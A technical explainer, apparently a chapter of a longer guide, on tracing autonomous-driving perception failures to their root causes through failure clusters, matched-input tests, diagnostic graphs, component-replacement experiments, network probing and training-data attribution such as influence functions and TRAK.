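HUDD and SAFE use the term "root cause cluster", but a cluster shows what failing images have in common, which may not be the root cause. Fahmy and colleagues begin with an ISO definition much like the one used here, in which removing the root cause reduces or removes the defect. They then describe root-cause analysis for a network as characterising the inputs that lead to wrong results, which is a different task. In an example they give, a network labels most female doctors as nurses, and an engineer notices that the misclassified doctors have long hair. The root cause is the shortage of female doctors in the training set, which the engineer can't see in the cluster.

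Attaoui and colleagues write that SAFE has no mechanism to "automatically determine the underlying cause for the observed failures". They advise engineers to inspect the clusters for major problems such as a missing class, then to retrain, and to change the network's design if accuracy does not improve enough. In *HUDD*, Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) sort what they found in clusters into borderline cases, gaps in the training set, missing classes and unrealistic simulator images. They note that retraining addresses only the borderline cases and the gaps. The clusters don't come with these labels, so an engineer has to work out which one applies.

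Attaoui and colleagues tested how well people can tell what the images in a cluster have in common. They showed 19 doctoral students random images from SAFE's clusters, and each student answered one question with 5 images, one with 10 and one with 15. With 5 images, 17 of the 19 students (89 per cent) chose the right answer, compared with 84 per cent with 10 images and 74 per cent with 15. The decline could easily be chance in such a small group, but more images didn't help. A larger sample is more likely to include an image that doesn't fit, which can mislead someone looking for a feature that all the images share.

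The students ticked answers on a prepared list, such as "The eyes are abnormally open", so they did not have to think of the feature themselves. They also only had to identify what the images had in common, not why the network failed. In the later comparison of 99 methods, the researchers cite this study as proof that five images are enough to identify the root cause of a failure, but the study did not test that.

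Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) set a more realistic task in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They showed 15 people 40 groups of images from an object detector, produced by two slice discovery algorithms and a simple baseline, and asked them to describe in their own words where they thought the detector did badly. The algorithms gave some benefit over the baseline, but participants struggled to form hypotheses from the images.

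Ten photographs of skiers the network missed may suggest snow, bright light, unusual poses, bulky clothing or the skis themselves as the cause, and engineers would collect different images for each. A coherent group can therefore still lead to the wrong hypothesis. With 15 participants, the study can't settle how often this happens, and engineers who know their own network might do better. But the study suggests that a cluster's description should be treated as a hypothesis until someone tests it.

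### The matched-input check

The most direct test is to change the suspected feature and keep everything else as similar as possible. Engineers collect or generate new images with the feature and a matched set without it, then compare the error rates. The images must be new because the cluster contains only failures, so reusing its images would give an error rate of 100 per cent.

Suppose the team suspects low sun. It finds 200 new images of pedestrians in low sun and 200 others without it, matched for distance, size in the image, clothing and type of road. The network misses 24 people in low sun and 8 in the other set, or 12 against 4 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

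√(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) = 0.027

so low sun adds roughly 3 to 13 percentage points to the miss rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

Comparing pairs of the same scene is better still. The team could render each scene in a simulator with the sun low and then high. Most pairs will have the same result both times, and only the pairs with different results help show whether the sun's height matters. Suppose the network misses the person only in low sun in 20 pairs, and only in high sun in 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided in that direction less than once in 1,000 tries. The team could easily test the white teeth in the same way, by rendering the same heads with their mouths closed.

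A single comparison can blame the wrong feature when two work together. The team may therefore need all four combinations of sun and coat:

| Share of pedestrians missed (invented figures) | Light coat | Grey coat |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 4% | 5% |
| Low sun | 6% | 30% |

The network has trouble separating dark figures from glare. It performs nearly as well on people in light coats in low sun as in high sun, so new images of them would do little to correct the weakness. If half of the people in each set wore grey, a comparison of low and high sun alone would give failure rates of 18 and 4.5 per cent, and the team would wrongly conclude that the network performs poorly in low sun whatever people wear.

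Testing for changes in rare failures takes far more images. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the team would need about 23,500 images in each set. As with tests for distribution shift, a team that checks many features at once needs to use a stricter significance level or retest any positive result on another set of images.

Edited and simulated images can mislead the team because the network may react to side effects of the editing. A program that adds glare, for example, also changes edge sharpness and fine noise. The team can check for this by running the same program on other images with the glare set to zero, or by adding glare far from the pedestrian. If the miss rate rises there as well, the editing is probably at fault. A few staged scenes on a test track, with a dummy in a grey coat at the right hour, can then show whether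 the effect also occurs with a real camera.

When the hypothesis passes, the team has established a triggering condition. It knows that a grey coat in low sun makes the network miss people, but not yet what to correct. The training set may contain too few such images, or the camera's exposure control may have removed the contrast before the image reached the network.

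## How is a failure traced to the component where it began?

A camera image passes through exposure control, a detector, a step that combines detections from several sensors, and a tracker before it reaches the planner. Any of these stages can lose a pedestrian. If the detector found a backlit pedestrian but a later filter discarded the detection, retraining the detector on more backlit images won't help.

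### How a wrong output travels

Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (2025), describe how Autoware, an open-source driving system, combines a camera and a lidar:

1. A neural network called CenterPoint detects objects in the lidar's points, and a validation step discards doubtful detections.
2. A clustering algorithm groups lidar points that lie close together, without recognising what they belong to, and a shape estimator fits a box to each group.
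3. Another neural network, YOLO, detects objects in the camera image, and a fusion step matches them with the lidar clusters.
4. Further steps merge the results of these branches into one list.
5. A tracker follows the objects on the list from frame to frame and passes them on.

In one bug that Autoware's users reported, the car did not detect a truck in front of it. The CenterPoint detector had missed the truck. The clustering algorithm had grouped the truck's points wrongly, and the shape estimator then gave it the wrong shape. The developers fixed the bug by raising the estimator's size limit for trucks. An engineer who looked only at the end of the pipeline would have seen that the tracker listed no truck and might have started debugging the tracker.

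The symptom can also appear outside perception. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives an example from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake, because the prediction module had wrongly forecast that the other vehicle would move into the car's path. The behavior could be mistaken for that of an overly cautious planner.

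A failure that looks like a perception error can begin elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that Autoware stopped in front of an uphill ramp even though its final object list was correct. The planner was also receiving unfiltered lidar points, and it treated the points on the ramp as an obstacle.

Failures in robotic systems often seem to involve several components, even when the fix is in a single file. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) attributes this finding to Timperley and colleagues, who studied 221 bugs in seven systems. A list of all the components with wrong outputs is therefore only a starting point, because some of them processed bad input correctly.

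### Comparing the outputs with each other

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) looks for the failing components while the car is driving, when there is no ground truth. It represents the pipeline as a diagnostic graph, with a node for each way a component or its output can fail, such as "the camera's list is missing an object". Other nodes represent tests that compare two outputs, and lines connect each test to the failures it could reveal. The tests are simple. One counts the objects that two detectors report in the area both can see, and fails if the numbers differ.

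A failed test shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which. Several tests together can narrow it down. Imagine that the car approaching the woman in the grey coat has separate detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a test for each pair:

| Detectors that miss the woman | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | pass | pass | pass |
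| camera | fail | fail | pass |
| lidar | fail | pass | fail |
| radar | pass | fail | fail |
| camera and lidar | pass | fail | fail |

If the two tests that involve the camera fail and the lidar–radar test passes, the simplest explanation is that the camera detector is wrong. Antonante and colleagues turn this reasoning into an optimisation problem. Each possible failure i gets a variable f_i, which is 1 if the failure is present and 0 if not, and a program finds the values that

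minimise Σ_i f_i, subject to every test result being possible given f.

The bottom two rows of the table show how this can go wrong. When the camera and lidar both miss the woman, their lists agree, and the test results are the same as if the radar had reported someone who wasn't there. The smallest explanation is then a radar failure, even though only the radar detected her. If all three sensors miss her, every test passes.

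Antonante and colleagues call a graph κ-diagnosable if the test results correctly identify the failing parts whenever at most κ parts fail at once. The three-sensor example is 1-diagnosable. With pairwise tests of this kind, κ cannot exceed (n − 1)/2 for n outputs, because if half of the outputs are wrong, they may agree with each other, and the tests cannot distinguish them from the correct half. Identifying any two simultaneous failures therefore takes at least five comparable outputs, more than most cars have for the same stretch of road.

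Diagnosability also depends on how reliable the tests are. The system Antonante and colleagues built for their experiments is 5-diagnosable if a test fails whenever any output it compares is wrong. It is 3-diagnosable if a test may pass when all the failures it checks for are present. They describe tests that may pass whenever anything is wrong as the easiest to build, but with these tests κ drops to zero and there is no guarantee. Their smallest-set program assumed this kind of test.

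### Allowing for false alarms

If only the camera–lidar test fails in the example above, it is probably a false alarm, perhaps because the woman was at the edge of one sensor's field of view. If the camera were wrong, the camera–radar test should also have failed, and if the lidar were wrong, the lidar–radar test should also have failed. The only explanation that fits the assumptions behind the table is the absurd one that all three detectors are wrong.

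A probabilistic version of the graph can take this into account. The chance that a test passes is

P(pass) = Π_i (1 − d_i)^f_i · (1 − a_i)^(1 − f_i)

where d_i is the chance that the test catches failure i, and a_i the chance of a false alarm about it. The program combines these probabilities with how often each failure normally occurs and looks for the most likely explanation. If each detector is wrong in 5 per cent of frames, with d = 0.9 and a = 0.02, then a false alarm is about eight times as likely as a camera failure when only the camera–lidar test fails.

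The formula is wrong in the case that matters most, when both detectors miss the same pedestrian. It treats each detector's error as a separate chance for the test to fail, so with these numbers it puts the chance of passing at only 1 per cent. But the two detectors agree with each other, so the test will normally pass.

A third version uses a graph neural network for this inference, trained on examples with known failures. The network passes numbers along the edges of the graph for several rounds and then classifies each possible failure as present or absent.

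Antonante and colleagues tested all three on Apollo in a driving simulator, using one lidar, one radar and a front camera to detect obstacles. They monitored four components (three detectors and the fusion step) with 18 tests. The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned lorry, and two turkeys on the road. They collected 1,650 snapshots and set aside 165 for testing. They used two simple rules as baselines. One treats every output in a failed test as wrong. The other always attributes the failure to the less reliable sensor, using a fixed ranking in which radar is the most reliable and the camera the least.

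| Share of failures correctly marked as present or absent (per cent) | Outputs | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic graph | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| Best graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Smallest set of failures | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| Fixed reliability ranking | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Everything in a failed test | 89.1 | 72.1 |

The probabilistic graph was the best at finding wrong outputs, but the fixed ranking was better than all three graph methods at finding failing components. The accuracy figures overstate how well the methods detect failures, because most failures are absent most of the time and each absent failure that a method doesn't report counts as a correct answer. The probabilistic graph found only 67 per cent of the failures that were present, and 85 per cent of the failures it reported were real.

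A more serious problem for root-cause analysis is that Antonante and colleagues counted a component as failing whenever its output was wrong. If all three detectors miss a turkey, the fusion step has nothing to fuse and its list is wrong, so it counts as failing too. The right-hand column therefore shows how well each method finds components with wrong outputs, not how well it finds the component where the failure began.

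The graph is more convincing as a warning system. In an extra scenario where a deer crosses the road, the radar detected the deer but the camera did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning time was 7.5 seconds and there were no false alarms. But for a few metres the deer was outside the radar's field of view, and both the camera and lidar missed it. Their object lists therefore agreed, the tests passed, and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

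The probabilistic method takes less than 4 milliseconds per snapshot, so a car could run it all the time and save the test results with each clip. Engineers would then know, before opening the recording, which outputs had disagreed.

### Replacing an output and running the scene again

Wang and colleagues use an experiment to separate the component that caused a failure from those that only passed it on. They replace a suspected component's output with the correct one, rerun the scene, and check whether the final output is now right.

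They distinguish four ways in which a component's output can be wrong:

- An object is missing.
- The output contains a ghost, an object that doesn't exist.
- An object has the wrong class, such as "car" for a pedestrian.
- An object has the wrong parameters, meaning that its position, size or speed is off by more than a set limit.

The procedure starts with a failure in a simulator, where the true position and class of every object are known. Software compares each component's output with the truth and notes which of the four problems the output has. It then draws a causal graph of the components with wrong outputs, adding an arrow wherever one component feeds another. The graph shows every route by which the failure could have reached the final list.

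Components in Autoware send their outputs as messages on named channels. To replace a component, the software starts a substitute that sends correct messages on the same channel at the same rate. Before replacing anything, the software checks that the failure recurs. Otherwise, the replacement could seem to have fixed an intermittent failure that stopped on its own.

The order of the experiments matters because replacing the output of the tracker, the last component, would fix any perception failure, wherever it began. Where several branches meet, the search corrects the output of the branch with the fewest components before it. If the merged output is then right, the search continues in that branch and drops the others. If the merged output is still wrong, the merging step is itself a cause, because it received a correct list and failed to use it.

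Within a branch, the search works by halves. Take a chain of four components, a detector, a filter, a merger and a tracker, where the detector misses a traffic cone and the merger would have discarded it anyway:

1. The search corrects the outputs of the detector and the filter. The cone is still missing at the end, so there is a cause in the second half.
2. It also corrects the merger's output. The cone appears, so the merger is a cause and the tracker is not.
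3. It goes back to the first half and checks the filter's output instead of the final list. With the detector's output corrected, the cone gets through the filter, so the detector is a cause and the filter is not.

The search can therefore handle cases like the glare and the parked van, where correcting only one of two causes does not fix the failure. Wang and colleagues found a real case in Apollo, which missed two pedestrians. Apollo still missed them when only the camera detector was corrected, because the fusion step was also discarding detections it received.

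### How well the search works

Wang and colleagues collected seven groups of real Autoware bugs from public reports and created 100 variants of each in a simulator by changing the objects, distances, weather and lighting. They also planted failures in twelve more groups of 100, half of them with one failing component and half with two.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with three existing ones. DVCA, from research on automated driving, uses a binary search that stops once it has found a cause. AID, a general debugging method, assumes there is only one root cause. RCD comes from cloud computing, and they gave it the same causal graph as their own method.

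The measure in the first three rows is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of the named components that were causes, and recall (R) is the share of the causes that the method named.

| Average (per cent) | Wang and colleagues | AID | DVCA | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs, F1 | 95.4 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 47.2 |
| One planted failure, F1 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 87.1 |
| Two planted failures, F1 | 88.6 | 63.6 | 57.3 | 59.6 |
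| Two planted failures, recall | 89.8 | 47.7 | 43.0 | 50.3 |

All four methods are good at finding a single planted cause. When two causes are planted, the baselines find about half of them, as one would expect of methods that stop after finding one. The new method needed about three replacements and under five minutes per failure on the real bugs.

The 95 per cent figure has limited generality because the 700 scenes contain only seven groups of bugs, all of which ended in a missing object. In three groups, part of the reference answer (a validation step that discarded good detections) came from the method itself, although Autoware's developers confirmed it.

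Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. In one bug, CenterPoint missed a cyclist close to a car, and the clustering algorithm merged the cyclist and the car into one object. Repairing either branch would have let the pipeline detect the cyclist, so Wang and colleagues gave full marks for naming either one. When they instead required the components from every branch, the average F1 fell from 97.5 to 78.3 per cent in the pipeline with camera and lidar, and from 90.1 to 66.7 per cent in the one that merges two lidar branches.

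The lenient score is fair if the aim is to find one sufficient repair. But the cyclist disappeared only because two detectors failed together, so a developer who repairs just one leaves the car with no backup for detecting cyclists beside cars. Restoring the redundancy requires the full list of failed components, which the method finds less reliably.

There is little evidence from outside the simulator. Wang and colleagues drove a test car around a small community and recorded two failures, one involving a pedestrian standing next to a parked car and the other a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. Neither failure remained after the replacements. The method also identified the right components in ten cases on Apollo, four of which had deliberately introduced faults.

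### What a successful replacement leaves open

A simulator provides the correct outputs, but for a failure on the road, somebody has to produce them. The network misses the woman in the grey coat for 1.6 seconds, or 16 images at ten a second, so an annotator could draw the missing boxes in a few minutes. If all 288 daily field failures in the earlier fleet example lasted as long, annotators would have to label about 4,600 images a day, so it makes more sense to test a few failures from each cluster. The engineers also need a recording that they can replay through the whole pipeline.

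*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* proposes diagnosing failures from the incident recording alone, without running anything again. This suits failures that nobody can reproduce. However, the method only ranks hypotheses, so the top one would still need to be tested with a replacement experiment.

Wang and colleagues also assume that each failing component on a branch is enough alone to cause the failure. Suppose the shape estimator draws boxes slightly too large and the next step has a slightly too strict size limit, and neither would cause a failure alone. Correcting the boxes would make the failure disappear, so the search would rule out the size limit as a cause. Wang and colleagues found no such case among the Autoware bugs and leave the problem open. But their sample included only bugs that developers had acknowledged and could reproduce, and a failure that needs two small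 deviations at once is probably harder to reproduce.

Replacing a component's output with a correct one can also implicate the wrong component. If the camera's exposure control has turned the woman and the background into the same white patch, no detector could find her. Replacing the detector's output with a correct list would still put her on the final list, so the detector would look like the cause. To rule this out, engineers would also have to replace the detector's input, for example with an image of the same staged scene at a different exposure. If the detector then finds her, the failure began before the detector.

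This method traces a failure only as far as the component. If the component is ordinary code, developers can then look for the fault within it, though this may take some time. Apollo's prediction module alone has over 29,000 lines, according to *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a paper on tracing failures to the code. If the component is a neural network, the method can establish that "CenterPoint missed the cyclist", but developers have to look for the reason in the network's training or its conditions of use.

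### Networks without separate components

Some newer systems replace most of the pipeline with one end-to-end network, which takes in camera images and produces the path the car should follow. The network's parts are trained together and pass each other long lists of numbers instead of readable lists of objects, so investigators may have no intermediate output they can check or replace.

Many end-to-end networks still produce intermediate detections. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, used these to sort collisions into perception and planning failures. They ran two networks, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, through simulated near-collisions and checked whether each had detected the other vehicle. DiffusionDrive had done so in 95.9 per cent of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8 per cent. Seyam and colleagues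 conclude that the weakness lies in planning.

The threshold for "detected" is generous because the network only has to find half of the vehicles' appearances between 5 and 35 metres away. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at a steady 50 km/h and first detects it at 21 metres would pass, although it needs 23 metres to stop. The collision would then count as a planning failure even though late detection caused it.

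The tally also can't show that a detection influenced the path. DiffusionDrive collided in 30 per cent of the runs where it detected the other vehicle and in only 17 per cent of those where it missed it. Most of the misses involved stationary vehicles, which the network seldom hit, so the difference doesn't mean that missing a vehicle is safer.

Seyam and colleagues then got better evidence by retraining only the planning part on 50 generated scenes mixed with normal driving, leaving the perception part unchanged. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent and SparseDrive's from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent. Perception can't have caused the collisions that disappeared, unless the planning part learned to compensate for perception's weaknesses.

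This work also includes a small adapter that gives the planning component a correct description of the scene instead of camera images. The adapter was used to generate difficult scenes, but it could also be used for a replacement experiment. If the planning component still steers into the other vehicle when given the correct description, the perception component probably did not cause the failure.

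### Reading and changing the inside of a network

Where a network has no readable outputs, researchers can try to decode its internal values. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal values as input, to predict which cell of an 8 × 8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, the driving networks often encoded the critical vehicle's future position too late.

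Jeon and colleagues then changed the internal values so that a wrong prediction became the correct one, and the car's own plan often shifted towards a safer path. This is the closest equivalent so far to replacing a component's output, and it suggests that the wrong prediction had contributed to the bad plan. But they read the new plan from the internal values with another probe, so the result doesn't show that the car would have driven differently. The networks also received the positions of other vehicles and a map as input, not camera images, so the experiment didn't test the effect of missed detections.

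Activation patching doesn't require anyone to know what the internal values mean. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the procedure for networks that turn images and text into actions. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same scene with high and low sun. They then run the low-sun image again, but at one point in the network they insert the values from the high-sun run. The effect at layer ℓ is

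effect(ℓ) = M(low sun, with layer ℓ's values from high sun) − M(low sun)

where M could be the network's score for "pedestrian". A large effect means that the inserted values carry information that matters for the output.

Unlike the method for Autoware, this method needs no correct output, only a matching scene in which the network succeeds. Each point tested requires another run, so a network with 40 layers and 1,000 positions per layer would need 40,000 runs for a single pair of images. A large effect shows where the missing information would have made a difference, which may be well after the point where the network lost it. For example, in a network where each layer feeds only the next, replacing a whole late layer always restores the good output, just as replacing the tracker's output does in Autoware.

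Adjusting a network's internal values can improve its behaviour without revealing the cause of a failure. *FailPatch* (2026), for example, reports that a probe on a robot network's internal values could tell steps associated with failure from normal ones with an AUROC of 83 per cent. When a failure seems to be starting, the system shifts these values towards those of successful runs.

### Can the network explain itself?

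Some driving networks generate a short text, such as "pedestrian ahead, slow down", before they select a path. This text may not be a reliable record of why the car acted as it did. If it doesn't mention a pedestrian, the network may still have detected her.

Replacement experiments give reason to doubt that a network's written reasoning shows how it chose its planned path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), researchers replaced the decision in a network's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and, in other runs, replaced the images. The planned path depended so little on either that they call the network's planning "effectively visually inert". If such a network's text mentions a pedestrian, that is no evidence that the network took the pedestrian into account.

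The result for one network may not hold for others, so investigators would have to test each one. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies such edits to four driving networks, deleting the reasoning, reversing it or inserting a mistake. The researchers considered three more networks but had to exclude them because their designs had no suitable place to change the reasoning alone.

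Other work produces candidate causes without testing them. *CorrectAD* (2025) uses a language model to describe collisions and name the causes they have in common, much like the captions for failure clusters. *UniSTPA* (2025) has analysts list in advance what could go wrong in an end-to-end system's data, labels, network design and operation. Investigators can use such a list as a reminder to consider the labels as well as the network, but they still need an experiment to find which entry explains a particular failure.

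## How is a failure traced to training data or to changed conditions?

Replacement experiments can show that the camera detector, and not the fusion step or the tracker, loses the woman in the grey coat. They can't show why the detector has this weakness. At least six explanations fit the same miss, and they call for different corrections:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
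| The cars run a different build from the one engineers tested | Run the same raw recordings through both builds | Only the cars' build misses her |
| The condition was rare in training | Retrain with more images of it, and separately with as many random images | Only the images of the condition reduce the misses |
| The training labels were wrong or inconsistent | Have new annotators label the images without seeing the old labels | They disagree with the old labels more often in low sun than elsewhere |
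| The network relied on a misleading cue | Change the cue and leave the person alone | The pedestrian score changes |
| The world changed | Compare error rates on matched scenes from before and after the release | The rate has risen |
| The sensor data do not contain the answer | Inspect the raw pixels, and stage the scene again at another exposure | The person stands out from the background only at the new exposure |

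Several of these can be true at once. For example, if glare hides pedestrians from annotators too, the few low-sun images in the training set will also have poor labels.

### The build, the pixels and the labels

Engineers should first check that the cars run the same build as the copy of the network used for testing, because later tests mean little if they don't. The car's software may shrink images differently from the test software, or compress them before the network receives them. Engineers also often round the weights to 8 bits, or 256 possible values, so the network runs faster on the car's chip. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists faults in the hardware or software around a network among the sources of distribution shift, so engineers can easily mistake a mismatched build for a change in the world.

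To test for a mismatch, engineers feed the same raw recording to both builds and compare the prepared image, the scores and the final list. Rounding will change most scores slightly, but it shouldn't turn 0.55 into 0.2. If a score differs that much, the engineers can swap one step at a time between the builds. If the car's network finds the woman when given the image that the test software prepared, the fault is in the car's image preparation and the weights are fine.

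The next step is to check the pixel values. A camera that stores 8 bits per colour can't record a value above 255. If the woman's coat and the glare behind her have both reached 255, no amount of training will help a network tell them apart in that image. If the values are 250 and 253, a network might still learn to use the difference, although a person looking at a screen sees only white. Finding the woman by eye in the raw image therefore proves that the information is there, but failing to find her doesn't prove that it is missing.

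People who test the pixels should see only the image that the network received. Label auditors also need the frames before and after it, and any lidar points, because the original annotators may have missed the same people the network did. Suppose the auditors check 500 low-sun training images and 500 others matched for distance and road type, and find 60 unlabelled pedestrians in the low-sun images and 6 in the others. Training normally treats unlabelled areas as background, so it has rewarded the detector for ignoring those 60 people.

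Labels can also be inconsistent without being plainly wrong, as when some annotators draw a box around a pair of legs behind a parked car and others don't. Teams can measure how often this happens by having two people label the same images independently. If the two disagree about 8 per cent of the pedestrians, a measured miss rate of 8 per cent may come more from the labels than from the network.

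### Too few examples, or a changed world

Engineers can test whether low sun was too rare in training without waiting for new training images. If they have 200 backlit images, they can train one network with 50 of them, another with 100 and a third with all 200, then run each on 100 low-sun scenes not used in training. If the misses fall from 52 to 41 to 30, doubling the number of backlit images again will probably help. If the misses stay at about 30, more images of the same kind would probably do little, and the labels, the pixels or a misleading cue are more likely causes. Chance can change each count by a few misses, so the engineers should train each version several times from different starting weights.

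A perception system can perform better in conditions that seem difficult, so an engineer who assumes that night is the problem may collect the wrong training images. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in more than 2,500 hours of driving, the system's miss ratio was 0.17 per cent at night and 0.67 per cent by day. The ratio was lowest in cities and reached 1.16 per cent on motorways. The paper also suggests that cars drive more slowly in bad weather, which gives the tracker more frames of each sign.

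The matched-input check for failure clusters helps avoid this mistake. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied the conditions around stop signs and found that, among the weather settings, fog density and the height of the sun affected detection most. A parked vehicle hiding part of the sign also delayed recognition. Engineers can then count how often such conditions occur in the training set.

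If a failure comes from changed conditions, such as the arrival of electric scooters or new street lamps, the network has become worse at a kind of scene it used to handle. Engineers can check this against recordings from before the release. If the detector missed 30 per cent of people in grey coats in low sun in the old recordings and misses 30 per cent now, the weakness was there all along, even if the first reports came in last month. If it missed only 10 per cent then, something has changed, and the engineers have to rule out the software build and an ageing camera before they attribute the failure to changed conditions on the street.

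### Misleading cues, and whether heatmaps reveal them

A network can learn to rely on something that often appears with an object but isn't part of it. If most pedestrians in the training images were on zebra crossings, the stripes may contribute to the pedestrian score. An engineer can test this directly by erasing the stripes from an image and leaving the person untouched. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and an equally large edit elsewhere in the image has no effect, the network was relying on the stripes.

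The test requires someone to suspect the stripes. Heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output, seem able to reveal a cue nobody has thought of. To test this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on partly synthetic images so that the networks verifiably relied on a chosen cue. They then applied three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for concepts that people can name, and rankings of training images.

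All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heatmaps could also suggest that a network relied on a cue when it didn't, so an investigator can't conclude much from a bright patch over the zebra crossing.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) later argued that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all, and proposed a score for comparing types of explanation. But this kind of test compares explanations from a network that relies on the cue with those from one that doesn't, and after a field failure the investigator usually has only the network that failed.

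*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) addresses the narrower problem of identifying which changed parts of an image made the network worse. The researchers simulated camera defects on small images, so they had an intact and a damaged version of each one. Their methods match new, unlabelled images to old, labelled ones, and the labels carried over were right more than 85 per cent of the time. The regions their methods highlighted matched the loss of performance better than those from rival methods, most of which had no correlation with it. Comparing old and new images provides more information than a single heatmap, though damage to real street images is messier than simulated damage.

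*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) points out that an ordinary heatmap shows which regions support the current output, but doesn't test whether changing them would alter the decision. The study used such maps to choose which regions to weaken in new training images. Gradient-based maps could mislead the training because they were coarse and unstable, while another attribution method, LIMA, brought consistent improvements. An investigator can reasonably use a heatmap to choose the next edit to try.

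### Influence functions

Data attribution scores each training image by its contribution to a wrong output. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the ideal score as the counterfactual change in the loss on the failing image if the training image had not been available. Measuring this directly for 100,000 images would require retraining the network 100,000 times.

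Influence functions estimate it from one trained network. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, trace the idea to robust statistics. Scaled to the removal of one image, the formula is

change in f when image i is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i)

Here z is the failing image, f is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on z, and z_i is one of n training images. The gradient ∇L(z_i) lists how the loss on image i changes with each weight, so it describes how strongly and in which direction the image pulled on the weights during training. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ gives a shift of the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat, and multiplying that shift by ∇f(z) gives the change in f.

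Suppose a "network" has a single weight, fitted to ten numbers by least squares. The best weight is their average, 5. One of the numbers is 14. If the loss is half the squared distance, the gradient for that number is 5 − 14 = −9 and the curvature H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 14 changes the weight by −9/10 = −0.9. The true change is −1.0, because the other nine numbers average 4.

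If f is the loss on the missed pedestrian, a positive result means removing the image would increase that loss, so the image was helpful. A negative result means the image was harmful. In the low-sun case, the most harmful images might be those in which annotators left a backlit person unlabelled.

The formula can also help with label audits. Setting z to the training image itself gives its self-influence, which is high when the network had to rely heavily on that image to fit its label. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes using self-influence to find mislabelled images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A correctly labelled image of an unusual scene may also score highly, because few other images support its label. Auditors should therefore check the highest-scoring images first rather than delete them based on the ranking alone.

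The formula has two problems in large networks. For a network with 10 million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but a network's loss has many dips, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of one.

### TRAK: a cheaper approximation

Park and colleagues replace the network with a simpler model for which attribution is easy. TRAK has five steps:

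1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights, near their final values. The gradient then represents each image.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to far fewer and roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. Calculate a score for every training image with a formula from logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
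5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, since most training images have little to do with any given output.

For a single network, the score of training image i in step 3 is

τ_i = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i · (1 − p_i)

where φ(z) and φ_i are the reduced gradients of the failing image and the training image, Φ is a table of the reduced gradients of all training images, and p_i is the probability that the network gives to the right class for image i. An image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty gets a score close to zero. TRAK scores the network's preference for the right class instead of its loss, so a positive score means that the image helped.

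*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations mathematically. The logistic-regression formula adds a negligible error. Treating the network as linear adds a substantial one, but the scores still separate highly influential images from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can remove this separation. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, but large perception networks often have more.

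### How well do the predictions match retraining?

Researchers check an attribution method by retraining the network without a random set of training images and recording how its output for a test image changes. They repeat this with many sets, then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, which is called the linear datamodeling score. The score is 1 if the method puts all the sets in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the actual one. Park and colleagues trained 500 networks for each test, five on each of 100 random halves of the data. The attribution method TRAK did about as well as a method that fits its scores to thousands of retrained networks, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

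The earlier paper *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep networks such as ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimates were highly imprecise. Details such as the network's width or the choice of test image strongly affected their quality.

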